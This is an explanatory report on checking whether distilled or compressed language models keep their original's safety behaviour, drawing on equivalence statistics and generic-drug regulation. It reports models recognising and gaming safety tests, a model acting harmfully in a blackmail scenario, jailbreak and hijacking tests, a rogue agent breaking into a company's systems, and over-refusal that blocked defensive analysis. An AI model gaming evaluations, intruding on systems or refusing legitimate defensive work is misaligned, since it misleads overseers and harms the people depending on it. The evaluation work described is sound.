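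Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tried the same harmful requests on eight open-weight models with and without tools. All eight refused less often when they had tools and were told to use them, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. In chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of requests and Gemma-4-12B refused 93.5%, so if one had been a copy of the other, it would have looked like an excellent match in a chat test. With tools, however, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma 78.0%.

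Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap partly to developers training and testing refusals mostly on text. The problem could be worse in a distilled model, because a student might learn to use tools from its teacher's coding sessions and to refuse from its own developer's chat examples, without ever seeing an example of refusing to use a tool. The gap also varied with the instructions in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Replacing neutral instructions with safety reminders reduced it from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The original and the copy therefore need the same instructions, or the tester may mistake the effect of different instructions for a difference between the models.

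To resist hijacking, a model has to recognise that a planted instruction did not come from the user, and a model that is good at spotting dangerous topics could still be bad at this. Results on privacy and on harmful requests can also differ. The models distilled from R1 leaked fewer personal details than ordinary models but gave far fewer safe responses to harmful requests.

Even tests with the same label can rank models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings from one common bias test were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models on four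 agent safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical, which is no more than chance would produce.

Small comparisons can also suggest patterns that aren't there. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent-safety measures seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. All three studies compared different models, not copies with their originals, and a copy's scores on different benchmarks might move together more closely. Testers can't assume this, so they should name the exact benchmark instead of reporting that a copy "matches on refusal".

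Excessive refusal should be among the behaviours compared because it can have serious consequences. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), leading American models refused to analyse data from the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

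### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI faced most of these choices in its July assessment. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, because results from Z.ai's service or another host could differ, especially for safeguards. As described earlier, it chose the 8-bit version and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used the settings Z.ai recommended. These settings mattered even in mathematics, where leaving out Z.ai's suggested prompt lowered scores by 5 to 10%. A tester who overlooked such a prompt could mistake the drop for damage from copying.

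CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards off, since a blocked answer would hide what a model can do. It tested safety on the versions the public gets, with the safeguards on. Both choices make sense, but the two sets of results apply to different products. A buyer who combined them would credit the public version of Claude with hacking abilities that its filters may block.

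The cyber results show why a tester needs more than one kind of request. CAISI wrote 30 questions about attacking computer systems, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and a public jailbreak made little difference. CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, in which an agent tries to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working exploit. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns.

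The two tests of GLM-5.2 differed in wording as well as in whether the model had tools. Only the questions stated a malicious purpose, so the results do not show that giving GLM-5.2 tools makes its refusals fail. CAISI interprets them as showing that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the user states no malicious purpose. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording, a tester would need to use the same requests in both settings, as Rodríguez and colleagues did. Security staff also build exploits to test their own systems, so whether GLM-5.2 should have refused depends partly on who is likely to use the model.

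In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so these figures can't show how much an attacker would gain.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it in tests that used emails, calendar entries and documents. Against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to each model, it resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

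UK AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, so the results can't show how K3's protections compare with those of Claude or GPT as the public uses them.

UK AISI and CAISI compared finished products from different developers, so neither assessment shows that distillation weakened a model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's performance, but neither organisation tested that idea.

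### Passing the usual checks and inventing steps

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Any developer's model can do the same after compression. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (Kennedy and Kennedy, 2026) examined three checks that developers use before releasing a compressed model. The first is perplexity, the exponential of the average −log *p* on ordinary text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting words. The second is a general-knowledge exam, and the third compares the internal outputs of the original and compressed models on random inputs.

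Kennedy and Kennedy then gave the models written procedures of ten steps, plus an eleventh that applied only under certain conditions, and asked for the exact steps in order. The prompt also included a second procedure as a distraction. They counted the steps each model listed that did not belong to the right procedure.

The clearest failure came from a version of Mistral-7B compressed by replacing its tables of weights with simpler approximations. Its perplexity was only 7% higher than the original's, well within the 15% treated as the usual limit, but it added about 1.7 more wrong steps per answer. Another version, compressed by deleting weights, had 18% higher perplexity but showed no clear increase in wrong steps. So the version that did better on perplexity, the standard check, was worse at following instructions. In a hospital or a power station, an extra step in a procedure could be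 dangerous even if the model had refused nothing and answered no harmful request.

The evidence from the other two models is weaker. A compressed Qwen3-8B added about 0.2 wrong steps per answer. The paper counts it as passing the perplexity check, but its perplexity was 17% higher, slightly over the limit. Llama-3.1-8B added many wrong steps only when it was compressed so heavily that it also failed the check. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and they listed steps without carrying them out. Kennedy and Kennedy also propose a way to predict the failure from the weights alone. It correctly classified all six versions they tried, but they had used those same six to set its thresholds. Until someone tests the method on new models, a developer that wants a compressed model to follow procedures should test that model on procedures.

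### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that Chinese models were rapidly getting better at recognising tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure and GLM-5.1 scored 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow gives a score of nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same measure. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that K3 referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, and that K3 sometimes mentioned a grader that did not exist.

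A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it. The Next Web says Kimi K2.6 adjusted its responses, which goes further than Chow's account. In Agarwal's audit, K3 said it was in a test in 98% of runs of a scenario involving murder and never acted harmfully. In a blackmail scenario, it said so in 91% of runs but acted harmfully in about a quarter of them all.

It can still distort a comparison between a copy and its original. If a model recognises a share *r* of the test prompts, the compliance rate the tester measures is

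measured rate = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

where *a* is its rate of harmful compliance when it recognises a test and *b* is its rate when it does not. Suppose that both models have an *a* of 5% and a *b* of 30%. If the original recognises 80% of the prompts and the copy 20%, the tester will measure 10% for the original and 25% for the copy, even though they would behave identically in ordinary use. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A copy with a *b* of 60% that recognised 90% of the prompts would score 10.5% and appear to match the original.

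A tester can reduce the problem by using tasks that resemble ordinary work, and by reporting how often each model mentions being in a test. That count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The AI judges in Agarwal's audit also missed some mentions he found by hand. For some models the problem may be too large to correct. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave test recognition as a reason it could not properly assess an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If the same happens with a copy or its original, the tester should report that the comparison was inconclusive, not that the models matched.

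## Testing statistically whether safety behaviour is preserved

Even a good copy rarely scores exactly the same as its original, so a tester has to decide how large a difference is acceptable and then collect enough evidence to rule out a larger one. Generic-drug companies do this under the 80 to 125% rule. AI developers more often publish two average scores and call the difference negligible without having defined "negligible" beforehand.

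### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a tester sends the same 600 harmful requests to an original model and its copy (the numbers are invented). The original complies with 12 and the copy with 18. The copy complies with 15 requests that the original refused, and refuses 9 that the original complied with. If copying had made no real difference, each of these 24 changes would be equally likely to go either way. There would then be about a 15% chance of at least 15 changes from refusal to compliance. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the tester reports no significant difference.

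The same results are compatible with a copy that complies 2.3 percentage points more often than the original, which would more than double the original's rate of 2%. The test was too small to tell whether safety behaviour was preserved. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, warns that failing to find a difference does not necessarily support a claim of equivalence. The FDA stopped using a similar test for generics because noisy studies were more likely to pass it.

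The coin-toss calculation is a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of only 0.3 points in the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also found a 4-bit version whose accuracy had fallen by 39 points, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran it. A developer should run this kind of test, but a clean result doesn't prove that the model is undamaged.

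### Testing against a margin

To show that copying preserved a behaviour, the tester has to assume the copy is unacceptably worse until the data rule that out. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the margin, the largest acceptable difference, before running the test.
2. Give both models the same requests, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Count the disagreements in each direction. Let *W* be the number of requests on which the copy did worse, and *I* the number on which it did better.
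4. Calculate the difference and an upper limit on it, and accept the copy only if that limit is below the margin.
5. Publish the result for each request, so that other people can repeat the calculation.

With *n* requests, the difference is *d* = (*W* − *I*)/*n*. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is

SE = √{[(*W* + *I*)/*n* − *d*²] / *n*}

and the upper limit is *d* + 1.645 × SE. If the copy's true difference were exactly at the margin, it would pass about 5% of the time.

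Suppose the tester had sent 3,000 requests instead of 600 and found the same proportions. The original complies with 60 and the copy with 90. The copy does worse than the original on 75 requests and better on 45. The difference is 1.0 point and the standard error is 0.36 points, so the upper limit is about 1.6 points and the copy passes a 2-point margin.

| Requests | Worse / better | Difference | Upper limit | 2-point margin | Significance test |
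|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 15 / 9 | 1.0 point | 2.3 points | Fail | No significant difference |
| 3,000 | 75 / 45 | 1.0 point | 1.6 points | Pass | Significant difference |

The two methods give opposite results on both tests. The larger test provides strong evidence that the copy is worse, but by less than 2 points. The smaller test cannot establish either finding.

This is a non-inferiority test, which suits most safety behaviour because nobody objects if the copy complies with fewer harmful requests. Where a change in either direction matters, the tester also calculates a lower limit, *d* − 1.645 × SE, and requires both limits to lie inside the margin. This is called the two one-sided tests procedure. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, explains the version for comparing two averages.

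Such tests are still unusual for language models. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) reports one for software that shortens users' prompts before sending them to a model. An AI judge gave each answer in 121 pairs a score out of 15, and the answers to shortened prompts scored 0.35 points lower on average. The researchers had set a margin of 1 point in advance, and the result passed. They also reported that an ordinary test found no significant difference, but only the test against the margin supports their claim.

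### Churn and the number of requests

Churn is the share of test items on which two models give different results. In the invented example, churn is 120 out of 3,000, or 4%, but the net difference is only 1 point because most of the changes cancel out.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how common this is using 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of those they disagreed on individual questions. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, each model correctly answered 34 that the other got wrong.

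Singh's figures come from tests of ability, not safety. They also come from compressed models, and churn could well be higher in a distilled student, which has its own weights.

High churn alone is not evidence of damage. Kübler and colleagues found that one 8-bit setting changed 8.7% of a Llama model's scores without reducing its accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Rerunning the unmodified model changed 1.3% of the scores, and running it with different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. A tester should therefore first compare the original with itself to see how much churn occurs when the model is unchanged.

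Churn largely determines how many requests a test needs. If the two models are truly equal on average, Singh's formula is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × churn / *m*²

where *m* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645, for a 5% risk of passing a copy whose true difference is at the margin. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842, for an 80% chance of passing a copy that deserves to pass, which statisticians call 80% power. With 12% churn and a 2-point margin, *n* is 2.487² × 0.12 / 0.02², or 1,855. Singh calculates that treating the two models' results as separate samples would raise this to about 7,700, so giving both models the same items saves a great deal of testing.

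Singh presents 1,855 as the requirement for a two-sided equivalence test, but it gives 80% power only for a one-sided test. When the models are truly equal, a two-sided test of that size has a 20% chance of failing on each side, so its power is only about 60%. Shieh's rule for this case splits the 20% risk of failure evenly between the two sides, which raises *z*₂ to 1.282 and the requirement to about 2,570. The 1,855 figure is still right for a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the copy is less safe.

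If the copy really is slightly worse, the test needs more requests, because *m* in the formula becomes *m* minus the true difference. If the true difference in the invented example is 1 point and churn is 4%, the tester needs about 2,470 requests for an 80% chance of passing a 2-point margin, so 3,000 were enough and 600 were far too few.

### What developers publish

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as its original. They came from research papers, developers' model descriptions and software vendors' documents. None included a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a figure that the developer measured afterwards. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks it covered, although three came with such results for other tasks.

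Test size was less of a problem. Five sources reported too little to check, but ten of the other eleven had used enough questions for a 2-point margin and would still have enough after the two-sided correction. Singh does not call any of the claims false, but without item-by-item results an outsider cannot count the churn or repeat the test.

The files would take up only a few megabytes for several thousand items. Safety tests need more care, because publishing harmful requests and their answers could help an attacker, and a developer could train a copy to refuse exactly those requests. One solution is to publish a pass or fail for each numbered request and show the full text only to reviewers who have agreed to protect it.

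### When a copy passes but harm rises by half

The copy in the invented example passed even though it complied with 90 harmful requests, 50% more than the original's 60. A 2-point margin is strict for a behaviour that occurs half the time but very loose for one that occurs 2% of the time, because it could allow the rate to almost double.

A limit on the ratio of the two rates would catch this. The observed ratio is 1.5, and an approximate upper limit is

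1.5 × exp(1.645 × √[(*W* + *I*) / (60 × 90)]) = 1.5 × exp(1.645 × √[120/5,400])

or about 1.9. The copy would fail any ratio limit below that, including the 1.25 used for drugs.

Testing a limit on the ratio of the two models' compliance rates takes many requests when harm is rare. Suppose both models truly comply with 2% of requests, and their outcomes differ on 3% of requests (the churn). For 80% power, it would take about 9,300 requests to show that the copy's rate is less than 1.25 times the original's, but only about 460 to show that it is less than 2 percentage points higher.

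A ratio also prevents the developer from gaming the test by padding it with easy requests. Adding 3,000 requests that both models refuse would cut the difference from 1.0 point to 0.5 but leave the ratio at 1.5. Shortening the test to save money can instead increase the difference. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items on which the models are unlikely to disagree, which almost halved one large exam and kept most of the disagreements. The same damage is then a larger share of the test, so a margin in points applies only to the set of requests it was chosen for.

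For the most serious harms, the tester needs an absolute limit on the copy's rate of harmful answers, because a copy that matches a dangerous original is also dangerous. Even if a copy refuses all 3,000 test requests, its true rate could still be close to 0.1%, since a model with that rate would give no harmful answers in about 5% of such tests. At 0.1%, a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million requests without a harmful answer.

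### Who should set the margin

AI has no equivalent of the clinical judgement behind the FDA's limits for generics. Singh's 2-point limit is reasonable for exam scores, but he did not derive it from any estimate of harm.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to an official rule. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if the model meets several conditions. One is that its scores on tests of general and dangerous abilities are no higher than the reference's "within a negligible margin of error". The code also tells developers to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but it gives no number for either margin.

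The ability scores in that rule show whether a new model could do more harm than the reference model, but they don't show whether it still refuses harmful requests. For safeguards, the code requires only that the developer knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk, so a company that has not tested the copy's refusals might meet this requirement. The developer must also have detailed knowledge of the reference model, so a company that had distilled a rival's closed model could hardly use that model as its reference.

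It is better to set a margin by considering its consequences. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a year, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 2,000 additional harmful answers. That might be tolerable if the answers are insults but intolerable if they explain how to grow a pathogen, so each kind of harm needs its own margin. The copy's developer should not choose the margins alone, because a wider margin is easier to meet and cheaper to test. Halving the margin makes the test about four times as large.

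Margins can also add up. If each new model in a series is a copy of the last, and each is allowed to be 2 points worse than the model it was copied from, the fifth copy could be 10 points worse than the original. Testing every copy against the original prevents this. The FDA does the same with generics, comparing each one with the approved reference drug rather than with another generic.

### Errors in grading

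The calculations above assume that the tester can tell which answers are harmful. When there are thousands of answers, testers usually have another AI model judge them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that such judges miss some harmful answers and wrongly flag some harmless ones, at rates that can vary across a test.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If the original model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.8%. If the copy gives them 3% of the time, the measured rate will be about 3.7%. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9 percentage points, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Random errors of this kind make the two models look more alike, so a bad copy is more likely to pass.

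Judge errors that differ between the models are worse. If the copy's style makes its answers harder to judge, the judge might catch only 60% of the harmful ones. The copy's reported rate would then be 0.6 × 3% + 0.01 × 97%, or about 2.8%, and the models would appear identical. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues more generally that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction for the judge's errors may suit one model better than the other.

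Testers can estimate a judge's errors by having people label a sample of the answers. If *s* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* is the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops such a correction, with confidence intervals that allow for the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample. When a copy is compared with its original, people should label answers from both without knowing which model wrote them. Kaya's study of 4-bit models shows why this is needed, since hand labelling found a much larger increase in harmful answers than the AI judge did.

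Simple scoring programs can go wrong too. Singh scored one model's answers to a mathematics test with two standard filters, and measured an accuracy of 23.2% with the stricter filter and 56.6% with the other. The stricter filter rejected many correct answers, for example because the model put a dollar sign before the number. A program that detects refusals by looking for "I'm sorry" could similarly miss refusals if the copy words them differently.

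### Repeated answers, retrained copies and repeated attempts

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. When Kübler and colleagues added a moderate amount of this randomness to a Llama model, about 20% of its scores on one exam changed from run to run. A tester can reduce this noise by collecting several answers to each request and comparing the two models' shares of harmful answers. The variance of the difference between those shares then replaces churn in the sample-size formula. Singh gives this extension but has not tested it. Ten answers to each of 3,000 requests provide less information than one answer to each of 30,000 requests, because answers to the same request tend to be alike.

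Training is also partly random. A developer who repeats a distillation with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices, will get a slightly different student. Singh's experiment with GPTQ and AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods, gives an idea of how much such randomness can matter. Each method uses a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and Singh drew that sample five times for each of four models. He compared the methods on a general-knowledge exam and a mathematics test, which gave eight comparisons. In five of them, which method scored higher depended on the sample. With Llama-3.1-8B on the general-knowledge exam, GPTQ led by 1.8 points with one sample and trailed by 4.7 with another.

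Adding questions would not have solved this, because the differences between samples on that exam were larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. A buyer checking one released model can test that model alone, but a developer who claims that its distillation method preserves refusals needs to train several students and report all their results.

Retraining also gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. If each unacceptable copy has a 5% chance of passing, a developer has a 64% chance of getting at least one through in 20 attempts. Sun and colleagues address the same problem for AI agents that analyse drug studies, where developers keep changing the agent. They divide a fixed error budget among the versions, giving the *r*th version a share proportional to 1/*r*². With a total budget of 5%, the first version would get about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%.

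They also test every version on newly generated data. Otherwise a version could learn to pass every stored case and fail on others. Generating new data is harder for safety tests, because someone has to write new harmful requests that are as difficult as the old ones. A tester could instead keep a large private collection of requests and draw a fresh set for each attempt.

### Passing on every behaviour

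Requiring a pass on each behaviour separately makes failure likely even for a perfect copy. With ten independent tests at 80% power each, a perfect copy will pass all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power per test and more than twice as many requests. Results on related behaviours tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure would be somewhat higher than 11%.

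Kübler and colleagues offer two ways to test for damage across several tasks at once. The pooled test adds up the disagreements from every task, while the other test uses the task with the clearest drop. In their simulations, the pooled test was better at finding damage spread across many tasks, and the single-task test was better when the damage was limited to one. The single-task test is usually closer to what a safety tester needs, because protecting privacy better does not make up for helping someone build a weapon. Both tests were designed to detect damage, so neither can replace setting a margin for each behaviour.

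A test of ability also cannot replace a test of safety. *UniComp* (2026) compared 17 combinations of compression method and model. The amount of ability a compressed model retained predicted its truthfulness well, but had almost no correlation with its safety score (−0.04). Kennedy and Kennedy found a similar mismatch in one compressed version of Qwen3-8B, which did well on a statistical test of how faithfully it preserved the original model's outputs but added about 0.6 wrong steps per procedure.

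### Why averages say little about attackers

An average describes how a model handles requests like those in the test, so it can be a fair guide to ordinary use if the tester chose realistic requests. But attackers do not send a representative sample. They look for whatever works, then use it repeatedly and share it.

Suppose one jailbreak always works on the copy and never on the original. If it appears in 10 of 3,000 test requests, it adds only a third of a percentage point to the difference between the two models, so the copy can still pass easily. The jailbreak adds nothing if the test doesn't include it. Hidden triggers, such as the women's names in *Beyond Owls*, are even harder to catch.

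Two models with the same average compliance rate can also differ in how well they withstand repeated requests. For example, an original might always comply with the same 2% of harmful requests and always refuse the rest, while a copy has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful request each time it is made. If each request is tested once, both models comply 2% of the time on average. But an attacker who makes each request 100 times will succeed with about 87% of requests to the copy (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and still only 2% of requests to the original.

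Averages also hide which answers changed. In the prompt-shortening study, the average loss was well inside the margin, but several individual scores differed widely. In five of those cases, all consumer complaints about matters such as identity theft and frozen accounts, the model gave substantively different answers to the short and long prompts. The researchers attributed these gaps to randomness and the judge's sensitivity to wording. They may be right, but the differences could still matter to someone with a frozen account. In the invented example, a person should read all 75 answers on which the copy did worse, because one of them could matter more than the other 74.

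The tester has to attack the copy to find out how well its safeguards hold. The EU code calls for developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaks and against retraining meant to remove the safeguards. For a fair comparison, equally skilled attackers should have the same time, tools and number of attempts against each model, and should adapt their methods to each one. The tester can then compare how much effort the first successful attack took and how many kinds of harmful request each model eventually complied with. Replaying attacks developed against the original would favour the copy, because those attacks exploit the original's weaknesses.

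A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if an attack fails, other attackers, or the same ones with more time, might still find one. No number of test requests can rule this out, because the formulas above depend on a fixed set of requests and an attacker can always write a new one.

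## Inspecting how a copy was produced, not only how it performs

Every test described so far is reliable only if the tester has the real product and whoever reports the results is honest. Drug regulators have seen both conditions fail, and have also seen dangerous medicines pass honestly conducted tests that measured the wrong thing. They therefore inspect the factories and laboratories behind a generic drug as well as reviewing its test results.

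### Companies that tested the original instead of the copy

In the 1980s, some American companies passed the FDA's required comparison between their generic and the brand-name drug by sending the laboratory the brand-name drug in place of their own. Vitarine admitted doing this with Dyazide, a leading blood-pressure medicine, and withdrew its version, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* (1989). Bolar did the same with its generic Dyazide. The Pink Sheet's *Bolar Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted* reports that a former executive of PharmaKinetics, the laboratory that tested Bolar's drug, pleaded guilty to letting two Bolar executives switch samples there just before FDA investigators visited in June 1989.

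The 80 to 125% rule cannot catch this fraud. If a company compares the brand with itself, the true ratio is exactly 100%, and the 24-volunteer study described earlier would pass more than 95% of the time. Someone who looks at the tablets might notice. In 1982 PharmaKinetics staff refused to test tablets that Bolar had sent as its generic version of Mellaril, a psychiatric drug, because they suspected the tablets were Mellaril. Bolar then supplied tablets that looked like a genuine generic, and FDA eventually approved the product. FDA found the laboratory's letter about the first batch seven years later. The agency said the generic on sale was safe and effective, but it could not say the same about every Bolar product. After finding signs of another substitution, involving an antibiotic, FDA could no longer tell whether Bolar's version of that drug was equivalent to the brand, according to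 the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

Some companies also falsified data about their formulations and paid FDA chemists for favourable treatment. Lachman Consultants' *Whoda Thunk* (2014) reports that the scandal led to convictions of 22 companies and 70 industry and FDA staff, and to $50 million in fines. In 1992, Congress passed a law that let FDA ban offenders from the industry. Many of the first 38 people it banned had held posts such as vice president for quality control. Even after these reforms, an official told FDA's magazine that drug approval "is based on a system of trust", because the agency cannot audit every figure in every application.

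### False records and unreliable laboratories

In May 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian generics company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted selling adulterated drugs from two Indian factories and making false statements to the FDA, in a settlement that cost $500 million (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*). Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which check that a drug keeps its strength until its expiry date. Ranbaxy misreported when it had done these tests, and had kept samples in a refrigerator, where a drug usually breaks down more slowly. A tablet fresh from the factory could have passed any test of its contents and still become too weak a year later.

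According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the government had already found that Ranbaxy lacked written records showing that it had made drugs properly, and that it had not investigated signs that some failed their specifications.

A dishonest or careless laboratory can do even wider damage, because many companies may use it. In 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed more than 400 medicines that Synapse Labs, in Pune, India, had tested for European companies. Inspectors had found irregular data and poor documentation there. According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023), only about 35 of the medicines had enough other evidence of bioequivalence, and the agency recommended suspending the rest. EMA's *Synapse* (2024) explains that the agency dropped this recommendation for one of them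 after a re-examination. EMA acted because the companies could no longer show that their products matched the originals, although it had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective.

The United States had a similar case at the Houston laboratory of a company called Cetero. The FDA concluded that more than four years of the laboratory's studies might be worthless. By then, it had approved about 100 drugs partly on the basis of the laboratory's tests. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that 81 of them were generics.

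Inspectors sometimes catch such problems in the raw data. Austrian and German inspectors of Panexcell, a laboratory in Mumbai, found that blood samples from different patients were exceptionally similar, according to EMA's *Panexcell Clinical Laboratories*. A summary with only the average ratio and its confidence interval would not have shown this.

### Contaminants that nobody was looking for

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract mainly from pig intestines. It is a mixture of sugar chains that varies from animal to animal, so the standard test at one time measured how well a sample prevented clotting rather than what it contained. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that this test relied on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker and therefore fail. In 2007 and 2008, some batches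 contained a modified sugar chain that also prevented clotting, so they passed the test but caused severe reactions in patients.

Devlin and colleagues put the deaths at more than 100 in North America alone, while *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* lists 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions. According to *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, someone deliberately added the contaminant in the first steps of production.

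Standards bodies then required manufacturers to check heparin's chemical structure as well as its effect on clotting. One method compares a sample with 16 characteristic signals from pure heparin and can detect the contaminant at 0.5%. But Devlin and colleagues warn that the new tests mainly target the contaminant that caused the last disaster and may miss a different one.

In November 2011 the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making the active ingredient in valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, hoping to raise output and cut costs. According to FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), a warning letter, the company did not properly assess whether the process could create impurities that damage DNA. The process accidentally contaminated the drug with NDMA, a probable human carcinogen from a group of chemicals called nitrosamines. Test charts from 2012 already contained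 an unidentified peak where NDMA was later suspected, but the company had dismissed such a peak as noise and investigated only after a customer complained in June 2018.

Zhejiang Huahai then blamed one solvent, but FDA found NDMA in batches from a process that did not use that solvent. The company also argued that predicting NDMA went beyond normal industry practice. FDA rejected this defence, although its own leaders later said neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how the impurity could form, RAPS reports. FDA had also inspected the company's sites in 2016 and 2017 and recorded other defects, but did not find the NDMA. Even if inspectors miss an unexpected contaminant, they can ask why a company ignored an unexplained result.

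### What factory inspection adds

Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules meant to prevent these failures. A drug maker has to write down how it makes each product, follow that procedure and keep records of every batch. It also has to check its materials and equipment, assess changes before making them, and investigate complaints and unexpected results. Inspectors compare the records with what happens in the factory. American law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker breaks these rules, even if nobody has found a fault in the drug. Testing finished tablets cannot replace these controls, because the test destroys the tablet, so a company can test only a few. If one tablet in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 30 will contain no bad ones 97% of the time.

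Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, argues that the American generics market rewards companies for cutting corners. Two companies can make the same approved design with very different equipment, staff and materials, but pharmacies and patients cannot tell which product is better. Manufacturers therefore compete on price.

Ball and four colleagues looked for evidence of this in reports of serious harm to patients. The FDA does not disclose which factory makes each drug, so they worked it out from a database of drug labels. They matched 1,284 generics from emerging economies, 93% of them made in India, with 1,159 from advanced economies, mostly the United States, that had the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. The study period was 2009 to 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking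 Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025). The drugs from emerging economies had 54% more reports of serious events, such as hospitalisation, disability and death. Older drugs, on which price competition is strongest, accounted for the whole difference, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry group, objected in a statement quoted by ThePrint that the reports cannot prove that a drug caused harm, that some products attract more reports than others, and that the database does not show how many people took each drug. The researchers did adjust for the volume of drugs sold, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Ball works, which partly answers the last objection. Ball is also right that random errors in the reports would tend to hide a difference, not create one, but the errors may not be random. Reports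 about certain valsartan products rose from 61 in 2017 to 165 in 2018, and a drug-information specialist told RAPS that publicity makes patients more likely to report problems. The study is a good reason to test older Indian generics, but the researchers did not test any tablets, so they cannot show that poor manufacturing caused the extra harm.

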